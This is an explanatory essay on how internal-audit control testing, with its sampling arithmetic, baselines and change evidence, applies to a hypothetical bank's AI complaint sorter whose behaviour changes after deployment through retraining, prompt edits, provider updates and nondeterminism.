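# Whether internal-audit control testing can verify AI systems that change after deployment

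## What auditors test, and how a deployed AI system changes

Internal auditing is an organisation's own independent check on how it governs itself, manages risk and guards against error. Much of the work is control testing, in which an auditor picks a safeguard, gathers evidence about it and concludes whether the organisation can rely on it. The usual tests suit manual steps and software that behaves the same way until somebody rewrites it. Organisations now use AI models for some of these steps, and an AI system's behaviour can change after deployment when somebody retrains the model, edits its instructions or replaces it with a newer one. Whether a control test still supports a conclusion about such a system depends on what the test established and what has changed since.

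A control is a manual or automated step meant to prevent or detect a specified error, such as requiring a second signature on large payments or using a program to reject any invoice without a matching order. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's standards, has a broader definition in its *Glossary Comparison* (2024), covering anything managers, the board or others do to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. The narrow definition works better for testing because a tester has to know which error the step is meant to prevent or detect. The error need not involve money. Under the rules of the Australian auditing standards board (AUASB), an assurance engagement on controls can concern anything the organisation does, from regulatory compliance to emissions reporting.

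### The complaint sorter

A hypothetical bank receives 5,000 customer complaints a month. Some are regulated, which means the customer must get an answer by a deadline and has a right of appeal. The rest are routine service matters. Clerks used to read each complaint and choose a queue, but the bank now uses an AI system, the complaint sorter, to do this. The sorter is built on a general-purpose language model that the bank rents from an outside provider and has adapted using its own past complaints. It also has a prompt (standing written instructions), a document store where the model looks up product terms and complaint rules, and a memory where the model keeps notes on corrections from staff. A complaint is misrouted if it goes to the wrong queue. Misrouting is most serious when a regulated complaint is treated as routine, because nobody then tracks the customer's deadline.

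The sorter is therefore an automated control. Accounting firms already treat AI this way. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for company managers, covers AI tools that carry out controls without human involvement, for instance by resolving exceptions, with management still responsible for the result.

How much the bank relies on the sorter depends on what people do with its output. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) offers a useful working definition of reliance, though it was written with financial reporting in mind. (COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private-sector body whose framework is the usual standard for internal control in the United States.) Under this definition, management relies on the AI if a reviewer approves an AI-made match based only on the AI's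 output, but not if the reviewer redoes the match, on every item or on a sample. At the hypothetical bank, nobody rereads what the sorter has sent to the ordinary queue, so the bank relies on it completely.

### Design and operating effectiveness

The most detailed public rules on testing controls come from a neighbouring trade, the external audit of company accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, sets them out in PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), its standard for auditing the controls that keep published accounts reliable. (Amendments due on 15 December 2026 change one planning paragraph and add a new one at the end; the paragraphs on testing stay as they are.)

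Under the standard, auditors test a control's design and its operating effectiveness separately. To test design, they assess whether the control would prevent or detect the errors that matter if people with the right authority and competence carried it out exactly as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, they check whether the control ran as designed and whether the person running it had that authority and competence. A design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if the control would miss its objective even when carried out as prescribed. Operation is deficient if a well-designed control did not run as designed, or if the person running it lacked the necessary authority or competence.

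If the sorter's prompt defined a regulated complaint as one that asks for compensation, that would be a design failure, since many regulated complaints never mention money. If the prompt is sound but the sorter still sends a tenth of regulated complaints to the ordinary queue, the failure is in operation. The half of the operating test that covers the competence of the person performing the control fits badly, because no person does the sorting. The auditor has to assess the people who configure and release the sorter instead.

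Auditors have four ways to gather evidence, which the PCAOB ranks from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, reading the documents and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. A walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction through the whole process and questions staff along the way, is ordinarily enough to test a control's design. Testing whether the control operates as designed usually takes more. Under the PCAOB's standards, a control can still count as effective despite some deviations, which are tested cases where it did not do what it should. Auditors use sampling arithmetic to determine how many deviations are acceptable.

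### Who tests, and by whose rules

Management designs and runs the controls and is responsible for them. At US listed companies, it also assesses each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. The external auditor, a separate firm, forms its own opinion on the same controls and reports it to shareholders and the board. Internal auditors work for the organisation but are not part of its management. In the IIA's terms, they provide independent assurance and advice, and they may not take on management responsibilities. So the bank's internal auditors could advise on how a committee should approve new versions of the sorter, but they could not sit on the committee and approve them.

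Internal auditors often test by the rules for auditing accounts for practical reasons, though nothing in the PCAOB's remit obliges them to test a complaints system that way. Managers must confirm in writing that they did not base their own assessment on the external auditor's tests, so they need their own testers, who at many companies are internal auditors. The external auditor may use internal auditors' work if they are competent and objective, but less of it as the risk associated with a control rises. This gives internal auditors a reason to test as the external auditor would.

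In KPMG's *The 2025 SOX survey* (2025), internal audit ran the tests of operating effectiveness at 53% of companies. (SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the law that requires the annual assessments.) Where the external auditor meant to rely on their work, 39% of companies used the auditor's templates or close copies, and 35% had changed their sample sizes to suit the auditor. At 52% of internal audit departments involved in this work, it took up more than two-fifths of all hours. The 146 respondents were all from US companies, and many were KPMG clients, so the survey covers only part of the profession. Auditors who spend this much time testing by these rules will probably also apply them to an AI complaint sorter. The legal pressure to test this way may weaken. According to Georgiev (2026), a law professor's comment letter, a pending proposal from the US securities regulator would exempt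 about 81% of the domestic companies analysed from needing the external auditor's opinion on controls.

### As of a date, or over a period

An external auditor's opinion on internal control applies to a single date, normally the last day of the financial year. The auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period before that date, but this period may be much shorter than the year. The PCAOB requires more for the audit of the accounts themselves, where an auditor who wants to rely on a control must have evidence that it worked during the entire period of reliance.

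The difference matters a good deal for a system that changes. Suppose the bank ran one version of the sorter from January to September and a better one from October. The old version misrouted 4,050 of 45,000 complaints (9%), and the new one misrouted 450 of 15,000 (3%). Under the PCAOB's rules for the year-end opinion, an auditor who finds that a new control does its job, and has been in place long enough to test, need not test the control it replaced. By analogy, an auditor giving an opinion on the sorter as of 31 December could test the new version alone and find a rate of 3%. Over the whole year, the two versions misrouted 4,500 of 60,000 complaints, or 7.5%. Both rates are correct, but a reader who took 3% as the rate for the year would be badly misled. AUASB tells practitioners to consider a similar risk, that readers will mistake a report on design and implementation for one on operating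 effectiveness.

Testing also tends to happen before the date the conclusion applies to. In KPMG's survey, 63% of companies split their tests of operating effectiveness into two phases a year. An auditor who tests in September and concludes as of December needs evidence about the months between. The PCAOB bases the additional evidence required on factors including the length of that gap and the possibility of significant changes during it. Where the risk is low, asking managers may be enough. For the sorter, their answers are weak evidence because managers can report only the changes they know about.

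Nothing extends the auditor's conclusion beyond the date of the opinion. The example report in AS 2201, whose wording auditors adapt for their own, states that projecting the conclusion into future periods carries the risk that "controls may become inadequate because of changes in conditions", or that compliance with procedures may slip. This warning is boilerplate in most audit reports, but it is close to the main finding for an AI system that changes every few weeks.

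### Process claims and behaviour claims

A favourable report on the sorter could rest on either of two claims. A process claim is that people followed a procedure, such as "no model version went live without approval". The auditor checks it by reading approval records and comparing their dates with the release dates. A behaviour claim is about what the system does, such as "it misroutes fewer than 5% of complaints". To check that, somebody who knows the complaint rules has to read complaints and judge where each one belonged. Neither claim implies the other, because a committee can properly approve a version that sorts worse than the last, and an engineer's unapproved fix can improve the sorting.

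COSO gives an example of a company seeking to support both a process claim and a behaviour claim. An AI agent posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence in a match exceeds a set threshold. The company logs any change to the threshold and requires several parties to approve it. These approvals support the process claim. After the change, staff sample the postings to confirm that they are accurate, which supports the behaviour claim.

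Under PCAOB rules, an auditor may not infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts and must test the control directly. KPMG similarly tells managers that when a control fails to catch an error, the deficiency is in the control, not the error itself.

Auditors test controls so that they can infer good results from a working control. This inference depends on the test of design. If the design is adequate and the control ran, errors of the specified kind should be rare. Change control is the procedure through which staff request, assess, test, approve, release and record a change. Suppose the auditor finds that a committee approved every release of the sorter. Those approvals are evidence about misrouting only if the committee had some way of knowing how each new version would route complaints. If its members saw a description of the change but no test results, the procedure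 may well be deficient in design, even if they followed it faithfully.

This gap seldom causes problems with conventional software. Unchanged code treats the same input in the same way, so auditors can still rely on an old test result if records show that nobody has changed the code. COSO describes generative AI as probabilistic and dynamic, and either property alone weakens that inference.

### How the sorter can change

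A version is one fixed combination of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), serving settings, prompt, document store and tools. The table lists the ways the sorter's behavior can change after its last test.

| Change | Example | Who makes it | Record at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The team redoes the whole adaptation on the last two years of complaints | The bank's model team | Yes, if the team keeps the data, the settings and the new weights |
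| Fine-tuning | The team trains the current model a little further on 300 misrouted card-fraud complaints | The bank's model team or a contractor | Yes, on the same condition, though a small job is easier to run without a formal request |
| Serving change | The provider runs the same model on other hardware or at lower numerical precision | The provider | None, unless the provider tells the bank |
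| Replacement | The provider retires the model and points the old name at its successor | The provider | A notice, if the contract requires one |
| New prompt | A compliance officer adds a sentence on how to treat threats to close an account | Anyone with editing rights | Only if the bank keeps a history of its prompts |
| New document store | The product team uploads revised overdraft terms | Often staff outside the model team | An upload date, and an approval only if the bank asks for one |
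| Accumulated memory | After several staff corrections, the sorter keeps a note that mortgage delays are routine | The sorter, in ordinary use | The note itself, until a later one overwrites it; no request and no approval |
| Shift in the complaints | A new fee brings in a kind of complaint the sorter has never met | Customers and outside events | Nothing in any change log; the evidence is in the complaints |

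COSO addresses many of these changes, including retraining, vendor updates and changes to prompts and retrieval sources, and notes that they can come "sometimes without visible notice". It recommends putting models, fine-tuning files, prompts and search indexes under the same access limits and approvals as any other IT asset. For uses with significant impact, it adds a log of prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins, with enough detail for an investigation. This should work for changes that the bank's own staff make, but it works less well for changes that the provider makes. COSO acknowledges that buying from a vendor limits what a company can see of model updates and their timing, and suggests that vendor changes may call for a duty to notify or for independent verification. Even an accurate log will show the same model name before and after a serving change.

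COSO also wants companies to reassess risk before a significant change affects operations. This assumes that someone decides to make the change. The last two changes in the table, a new memory note and a new kind of complaint, happen without such a decision, and neither changes the version as defined above.

The complaints can shift in two ways. A new fee changes the cases that the sorter receives, which is input drift. If the regulator instead widens its definition of a regulated complaint, some letters that belonged in the ordinary queue now belong in the queue for regulated complaints. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. The misrouting rate rises as soon as the new definition takes effect, even though the sorter routes exactly as it did at release and every approval is on file.

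## Testing a sample of cases

Somebody has to read complaints to support a behaviour claim about the sorter. An audit team rarely has time to read all 60,000 that the sorter handles in a year, so it reads a few dozen and infers how the sorter handled the rest. The usual method is attribute sampling, in which the auditor checks whether each sampled case has a given attribute and estimates how common that attribute is among all cases. In a test of controls, the attribute is a deviation. The American rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which dates from 1983.

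The conclusion covers only the cases the auditor sampled from, and those may come from a version of the AI system the bank no longer runs.

### The steps

To keep the numbers simple, this example covers only the bank's mortgage complaints, which arrive at a steady 1,000 a month. The auditor first defines the population, the set of cases that the conclusion will cover. Here it is the 12,000 mortgage complaints that the sorter routed between 1 January and 31 December. The auditor also has to define a deviation, for instance as a complaint in the wrong queue under the rules in force on the day it arrived. If the definition didn't specify the day, two testers could grade the same complaint differently after a change in the rules.

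Next the auditor sets the tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate at which the bank could still rely on the sorter. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less if the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more if other tests will also provide assurance. The auditor must also choose an acceptable risk of passing a control whose true deviation rate exceeds the tolerable rate. The standard mentions a risk of 5% to 10%, which auditors often express as 95% or 90% confidence.

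The auditor then draws cases at random and examines each one. A tester should decide which queue is right before seeing the sorter's choice, since it is easy to agree with a plausible answer after seeing it. If the bank has deleted a letter and the tester cannot judge the case any other way, the case ordinarily counts as a deviation.

Finally, the auditor compares the sample result with the tolerable rate. In PCAOB's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the sample has 60 items. The auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low if the sample has no deviations, and too high if it has two or more. The example does not cover exactly one deviation. At a true rate of 5%, about 19% of such samples contain one deviation or none, so an auditor who wants 95% confidence cannot accept even one.

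### Where the number 59 comes from

Suppose the true deviation rate is p. A randomly chosen case is clean with probability 1 − p, and n such cases are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the population is much larger than the sample. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely if p is as high as the tolerable rate. Writing β for the acceptable risk, the condition is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ β

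Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(β) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, both β and p are 0.05. Dividing −2.996 by −0.0513 gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 clean cases. For 90% confidence that the rate is below 10%, the auditor needs 22.

The 95% confidence level means that a sorter misrouting 5% or more of complaints will pass this test at most one time in twenty. A sorter that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to have an error rate below 5%, because that probability also depends on how likely that was before the test.

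A plan that allows no deviations needs the fewest cases, but good systems will often fail it. A sorter with a true misrouting rate of 1% has a 45% chance of misrouting at least one of 59 complaints. To allow one deviation at the same confidence, the auditor has to read 93 complaints.

Large firms nevertheless plan their samples on the expectation of finding no deviations. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts of six international firms. Most of those who gave figures used 90% to 95% confidence and tolerable deviation rates of 5% to 10%, which leads to samples of 22 to 59 cases. At two firms, a team that finds a deviation can double the sample and pass the control if it finds no more. This slightly raises the chance that a bad control passes. With 59 cases and then 59 more, a sorter with a true deviation rate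 of 5% passes 5.6% of the time instead of 4.8%. An expert at another firm said that its teams typically do not extend the sample, because they would probably find more deviations.

### Customary sample sizes

Auditors can also look up a sample size by how often the control operates. The table compares the minimum sizes in *Standard on Internal Audit (SIA) 5, Sampling* (2008), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), with examples that KPMG (2004) gave managers preparing for Sarbanes-Oxley assessments.

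| How often the control operates | ICAI, lower risk of failure | ICAI, higher risk of failure | KPMG examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarterly | 2 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Monthly | 2 | 3 | 2–4 |
| Weekly | 5 | 8 | 5–10 |
| Daily | 15 | 25 | 15–30 |
| Many times a day | 25 | 40 | 30–60 |

Neither document derives these numbers. A likely source for the larger ones is a minimum that nine firms, including Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, set in *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* (2004). They wrote that, for manual controls that operate often, a statistical sample typically doesn't provide high assurance if it gives less than 90% confidence that the deviation rate is at most 10%. By the formula above, meeting that minimum requires 22 cases, and 25 is a round number just above that.

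So the familiar sample of 25 tests whether the deviation rate is below 10%. If all 25 cases are clean, the auditor can be 93% confident that the rate is below 10%, but only 72% confident that it is below 5%. At 95% confidence, McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives an upper limit of 11.3% for 25 clean cases and 5.9% for 50.

The smallest samples in the table have little statistical meaning. If a monthly control failed in three months of the year, an auditor who picks two months at random has a 55% chance of missing all three failures. AUASB suggests not sampling monthly or weekly controls. The auditor can pick particular cases instead, but may not project the results to the others.

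Both sets of sample sizes are for manual controls, so neither quite fits the automated sorter. Auditors often test an automated control once and then check that nobody has changed it, but this approach has its own problems. An auditor who tested the sorter as if a clerk were doing the same work at the same speed would read between 25 and 60 complaints.

The usual tolerable deviation rates also suit the sorter poorly. In a traditional test, a deviation is often a missing sign of approval, and PCAOB points out that a payment without one may still be proper. Errors in the accounts are therefore rarer than deviations, which makes a 10% deviation rate easier to accept. Each deviation by the sorter, however, puts a complaint in the wrong queue. A 10% rate means 100 misrouted mortgage complaints a month, and nobody rereads the ordinary queue to find them.

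### What the arithmetic assumes

The population has to be complete. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor looking for amounts missing from an account will never find them by sampling the recorded amounts. An auditor who samples only the queue for regulated complaints has the same problem, because the worst errors are in the other queue. The population should include everything that arrived, including any letters that bypassed the sorter during an outage. If the auditor is drawing a conclusion about a period, ICAI also requires the population to include relevant items from the whole period.

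Even a complete list of cases can be the wrong one to sample from if the claim concerns only some of them. Suppose one mortgage complaint in five is regulated. A random sample of 59 complaints will then include about 12 regulated ones, and if the sorter got all 12 right, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 22% of regulated complaints. To test 59 regulated complaints, somebody would have to read about 295 letters, because the auditor can't rely on the sorter's labels to find them while checking those same labels.

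The formula holds only if cases are selected at random. Five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed also allowed haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks cases without a system while trying not to favour any. Only one of the five said it required a larger sample when auditors did this. ICAI permits haphazard selection, but not for statistical sampling. It warns more strongly against taking a block of neighbouring cases, which tend to resemble each other and differ from cases elsewhere. A block of the sorter's cases from one week in March would probably test only one version.

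Testers must also be able to recognise a deviation. The PCAOB notes that otherwise the test would fail even if they examined every item. A regulated complaint in the fourth paragraph of a letter is harder to spot than a missing signature. If testers notice only seven in ten misroutings, 59 apparently clean cases support only a claim that the true rate is below about 7%, and the auditor would need 85 to support a claim of below 5%. Auditors can avoid this problem by redefining a deviation as a complaint with no routing record, but they would then be testing the process claim that the sorter ran.

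The remaining assumption is that one process produced all the cases. AUASB considers sampling suitable for controls that staff or systems apply often and "in a uniform manner". A random sample gives a sound estimate of the average rate even when different processes produced the cases. Uniformity matters when the auditor uses that average to judge part of the population, such as the cases handled by the version now running.

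### An update on 1 October

Suppose the sorter misroutes 1% of mortgage complaints until 30 September. An update then takes effect, and the rate rises to 12%. The sorter misroutes 90 of the year's first 9,000 complaints and 360 of the last 3,000, for a total of 450 of 12,000, or 3.75%. The full-year rate is within a 5% limit, even though the error rate of the version in use on 31 December is more than twice the limit.

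The auditor's chance of drawing 59 clean cases depends on where they come from:

| Period sampled | True misrouting rate | Chance that all 59 cases are clean |
|---|---|---|
| January to December | 3.75% | 10% |
| January to September | 1% | 55% |
| October to December | 12% | 0.05% |

An auditor who samples from the whole year will usually find at least one misrouting. The typical result is about two in 59, or 3.4%. That is below the limit, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above it, so the auditor may decide to read more. A sample of 1,200 would typically contain 45 misroutings, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the year's rate was below 5%. That conclusion would be true, but it wouldn't help a customer whose complaint arrives in January, because it describes the average for the year. Reading all 12,000 complaints would give the same average.

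The dates of the misroutings are more informative than their number. Four in five misroutings fall after 30 September, although only a quarter of the complaints do. When errors share a feature such as a period of time, ICAI lets the auditor treat the cases with that feature as a separate population and test it further. An auditor who did so would quickly find the problem. But two misroutings are weak evidence of a pattern, and if the provider made the update without telling the bank, the change log has no entry to compare them with.

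### Interim tests and the roll-forward

Many auditors start testing before the year ends. In an interim test in late September, the auditor would draw the 59 cases from January to September and would find no deviations 55% of the time. The auditor then has to extend the conclusion to 31 December, which is called the roll-forward.

Under the PCAOB's rules, the evidence needed for the roll-forward depends partly on the control's risk and the interim results. Here almost everything seems to justify gathering little evidence, because the interim sample was clean, only three months remain, and the control is automated. The standard generally treats automated controls as lower risk if the general controls over computer systems work. So the auditor may just ask the sorter's manager, who may not know of the update, and pass a system that misroutes one complaint in eight.

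A small fresh sample would do much better. If the auditor reads 25 complaints from October to December, there is a 96% chance of finding at least one misrouting. With only five complaints, the chance is 47%. Smaller changes are harder to catch. If the update had raised the misrouting rate to 6%, which is still over the limit, there would be a 21% chance of finding no misroutings in 25 complaints.

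PCAOB advises that testing over a longer period provides more evidence, as does testing closer to the date of the opinion. The auditor can balance the two when a control is stable, but with the sorter, a longer period includes more old versions, and the last weeks of the year may offer few cases from the newest one. AUASB says that a report on operating effectiveness over a period ordinarily covers at least six months. It allows a shorter period after a significant change if waiting, or covering the time both before and after the change, is impractical. An AI system with a new version every month would always need that exception.

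### The cost of testing each version

One remedy is to sample each version separately. If the bank releases a new version every month, the auditor needs 12 samples of 59 complaints a year, or 708 in total. Reading them at ten minutes each takes 118 hours, compared with about ten hours for a single sample.

Auditors already divide populations into groups, or strata, usually to save work. AUASB explains that cases within a group vary less, so the auditor can reach one overall conclusion with a smaller sample. That saving disappears when every group needs its own conclusion. A smaller group reduces the sample only slightly, because the formula requires nearly as many cases from a version that handled 1,000 complaints as from one that handled a million.

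Good versions will also fail such tests regularly. If all 12 versions have a true misrouting rate of 1%, the chance that all 12 samples contain no misroutings is less than one in a thousand. The auditor should expect about seven misroutings among the 708 complaints and decide in advance how to handle them. Allowing one misrouting per version would raise the total sample to 1,116 complaints.

### Rare failures

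For some serious errors, a 5% limit would be far too high. Suppose the bank wants to know that the sorter sends an allegation of employee theft to the ordinary queue in fewer than 1 in 10,000 complaints. The formula requires 29,956 clean cases for 95% confidence. For small rates, dividing three by the rate gives a good approximation, in this case 30,000. At 1,000 mortgage complaints a month, collecting that many cases would take two and a half years, and the same version of the sorter would have to handle them all.

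With monthly releases, no version will route enough complaints for testers to confirm a very low error rate. Even if they read all 1,000 complaints that a version routes in its month and find no errors, they can conclude only that its underlying error rate is probably below 0.3%. They could instead test it on invented complaints about theft, which would show how it handles those examples but not how often such complaints arrive or how real customers write them.

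Engineers who assess safety-critical software have long had to do the same calculation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) includes examples in which a program must handle 4,602 demands in a row without failure, one fewer than the formula gives for 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Long clean runs can also mislead. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The sorter's failures would be correlated if it misread every complaint about a certain new fee. Selecting cases at random solves this problem for claims about complaints the sorter has already handled, but not for claims about future ones.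 *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a run of successes can have more pessimistic explanations than reliability, and that assessors need other evidence to rule them out. For example, the complaints that the sorter would sort wrongly may not have arrived yet.

### Whether versions are similar enough to pool

An auditor may object that this treats every update as a new system, when most updates are small. A sentence added to the prompt may affect only a handful of complaints, and discarding nine months of evidence because of it would be wasteful. Auditors also already pool work by different people. A year's sample of manual approvals includes work by clerks who were new, tired or about to leave, and auditors don't require 59 cases from each clerk.

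The comparison with clerks is only partly fair, because an update to the sorter affects all the complaints at once. If the bank had ten clerks with equal workloads and an error rate of 1%, and replaced one of them with somebody who made errors on 12% of complaints, the overall rate would rise only to 2.1%. The bank also knows when it has hired a clerk, but it may not know when the sorter has been updated.

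The argument that most updates are small is stronger, and it can justify pooling when evidence supports it. The most direct evidence comes from running both versions on the same complaints. If they disagree on only 1 in 200, their misrouting rates on those complaints can differ by at most half a percentage point. Without such evidence, pooling assumes what the auditor needs to find out.

An auditor can let old failures count against a new version, but needs a reason to let old successes count in its favour. The 2025 paper on conservative assessments discusses what to do when software fails during a test and engineers fix the fault. It cites a result by Littlewood and Wright (1997) that keeping both the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assuming that the fix changed nothing, is more conservative than restarting the count from zero. For the sorter, a misrouting in August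 should still count after an engineer rewrites the prompt in September. The same assumption is not conservative when the old record is good. In the October example, it would count nine months at a 1% error rate in favour of a version with a 12% error rate.

A history of harmless updates is one such reason, since Salako lists the past performance of similar systems among the evidence an assessor can weigh before testing. But it is weaker than it looks, because twelve harmless updates in a row support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that fewer than 22% of updates do harm. Applying this to the next update assumes it will be like the last twelve, which is hard to defend if they were edits to the prompt and the next one replaces the model.

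## Testing an automated control once and relying on it later

Auditors often test conventional software with one case for each situation it handles, and they rarely read 59 cases. In later years, they may skip these tests if they can verify that nobody has changed the program. This would save almost all the sampling work for the complaint sorter. But language models often don't meet the assumptions behind this method, which usually hold for conventional software.

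### One case per scenario

A program might approve a supplier's invoice only if it matches the purchase order and the goods shipped. To test it, an auditor might enter an invoice that matches, one with the wrong price and one with no order, then check that the program approves the first and flags the others. Three cases can be enough because, as KPMG explains, an automated control runs the same way until somebody overrides it or changes its logic, including the tables and files it uses. More invoices with the wrong price would follow the same path through the code.

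The PCAOB's rules do not prescribe this test, but they allow it. A walkthrough that includes performing the control again can provide enough evidence that the control operates effectively if the risk is low. The risk is generally low for an automated control backed by effective general IT controls (those over program changes, access to programs and computer operations).

The one-case test assumes that identical inputs get identical outputs and that the program treats all cases within a scenario alike. The second assumption matters more for the sorter. In the invoice program, a scenario corresponds to a branch in the code, so the error rate within it is usually zero or 100%. If the program wrongly approves credit notes, it approves all of them, and testing a single credit note exposes the fault. The sorter has no branch for regulated mortgage complaints, so it may route one letter about a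 late valuation correctly and misroute the next because the customer worded it differently.

A single complaint is therefore a sample of one. If the sorter misroutes 5% of complaints, it passes a test on one randomly chosen complaint 95% of the time. By the sampling formula, one clean case shows with 95% confidence only that the sorter misroutes fewer than 95% of complaints. Even if the auditor divides complaints into ten equally common types and tests one of each, a sorter with an average error rate of 5% can still pass all ten tests 60% of the time.

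KPMG advises managers to automate controls where the work needs no judgment and errors are easy to define, and to use people where the work needs judgment or errors are hard to predict. The sorter automates the second kind of work. COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change for generative AI, so that organisations set acceptable error levels on several measures instead of relying on a single pass or fail. The auditor can estimate an error level only from a sample, so the sorter's first test should cover at least the 59 complaints that a manual control would need. The auditor might still be able to avoid repeating that test.

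### Relying on a baseline

The PCAOB lets auditors rely in later years on their last direct test of an automated control, called the baseline. It calls this strategy benchmarking (AS 2201, paragraphs B28 to B33), which is unrelated to the benchmarks researchers use to compare AI models.

The rationale in paragraph B28 is that entirely automated controls are generally not subject to breakdowns caused by human failure. This is true of the sorter, which doesn't get tired and skip a letter. Without human failure, a conventional program has few reasons to handle similar cases differently, but a language model can still do so.

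Under B29, the auditor may conclude that the control is still effective without repeating last year's tests of its operation if general IT controls are effective and auditors continue to test them, and if the auditor verifies that the control has not changed since the baseline. The evidence needed to verify this may depend on how strong the company's change controls are. KPMG tells managers that they cannot rely on an automated control whose general IT controls are ineffective. It lets managers use benchmarking in their own assessments but advises them to consult their external auditors, who can rely on benchmarking only within limits.

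To meet the second condition, the auditor has to establish that the sorter running today is the one that somebody tested. A change log with no approved changes is evidence that no change went through the approval process, but an engineer with server access could have edited the prompt without filing a request.

B30 treats the files, tables, data and parameters that an automated control may depend on as part of the control. The PCAOB's example is an interest calculation that uses a rate table. Editing the table changes the interest without changing the program. The sorter's prompt, document store and serving settings play the same role as the rate table, but the effects of editing them are harder to predict, because one new sentence in the prompt could affect where the sorter sends any complaint.

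### Evidence that the sorter has not changed

B31 lists three factors that make a control more or less suitable for benchmarking. One is whether the auditor can match the control to a defined program within the application. An invoice check may occupy a single module, so changes elsewhere in the software don't affect it. But the sorter's routing depends on the same weights as everything else the model does, so the auditor can match it only to a whole version and must treat any change to that version as a change to the control.

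Another factor is stability, meaning few changes from one period to the next. A sorter that gets a new version every month is far from stable, because a baseline set in January no longer applies in February.

The remaining factor is whether the company has a reliable report of compilation dates, which show when engineers last built the programs now in use. A date earlier than the baseline suggests that the program is the one the auditor tested. For a language model, the closest equivalent is a hash, a short string that software computes from a file's contents. In practice, changing even one number in the weights always changes the hash, so hashes are better evidence than dates, which depend on a correctly set clock. The auditor should compute the hash from the files that the production server loads, because a hash copied from a register may not match those files.

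A hash covers only the files used to compute it, and it can't show how much a model has changed, because a trivial edit and a full retraining both produce a different hash.

If a provider hosts the model, the bank cannot hash the weights and has to rely on version strings that the provider assigns. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a field called a system fingerprint to help customers track such changes. A new fingerprint is good evidence of a change, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the bank has to trust the provider to update it whenever something relevant changes.

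| Evidence | Change it can reveal | Change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation date | Engineers have rebuilt the program | Somebody has edited a table that the program uses |
| Hash of the weights | Anyone has altered the model itself | Somebody has edited the prompt or replaced the serving software |
| Hash of the prompt and settings | Anyone has edited either | The model team has retrained the model |
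| Provider's model name | The provider has moved customers to a model with a new name | The provider has changed the model under the old name |
| Provider's system fingerprint | The provider has made a change that it reflects in the fingerprint | The provider has made any other change |

### Why a hosted model reverses the presumption

Under B32, benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software when the possibility of program changes is remote, for example because the vendor does not let customers see or modify the source code. This makes sense for a package that runs on the company's own computers, because the company's staff cannot rewrite it and a vendor's update normally takes effect only after somebody installs it, and the installation leaves a record.

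Customers of a hosted model also cannot access its code, but this no longer protects the baseline, because the vendor runs the model and can change it without anyone at the bank installing anything. The lack of access also prevents the auditor from checking the baseline. The auditor should therefore presume that a hosted model may have changed, unless the provider commits to a fixed version and provides a way to verify it.

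In one of COSO's case examples, a legal team used generative AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The vendor updated the software that turns scanned pages into text, and the tool's performance fell. The team found the problem through its quarterly monitoring and restored the old version within 24 hours. An auditor who had checked only the legal team's own prompts and approvals would have found nothing wrong. With quarterly checks, such a fault could go unnoticed for almost three months.

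### Identical prompts, different answers

Even if nobody has changed anything, a baseline carries over fully only if the sorter always gives the same answer to the same complaint, and language models often give different answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the output should then, in theory, be deterministic.

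*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test of whether a model gives the same output each time it receives the same prompt. The researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

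The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

Results vary between runs because of rounding combined with the way servers group requests from different users into batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) both give this explanation. This means the sorter's answer to a complaint can depend on how many other people are using the provider's server at the time. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor does many calculations in parallel and they finish in an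 unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects this for the calculations a model does when it answers a prompt, because an identical set of requests gives identical results.

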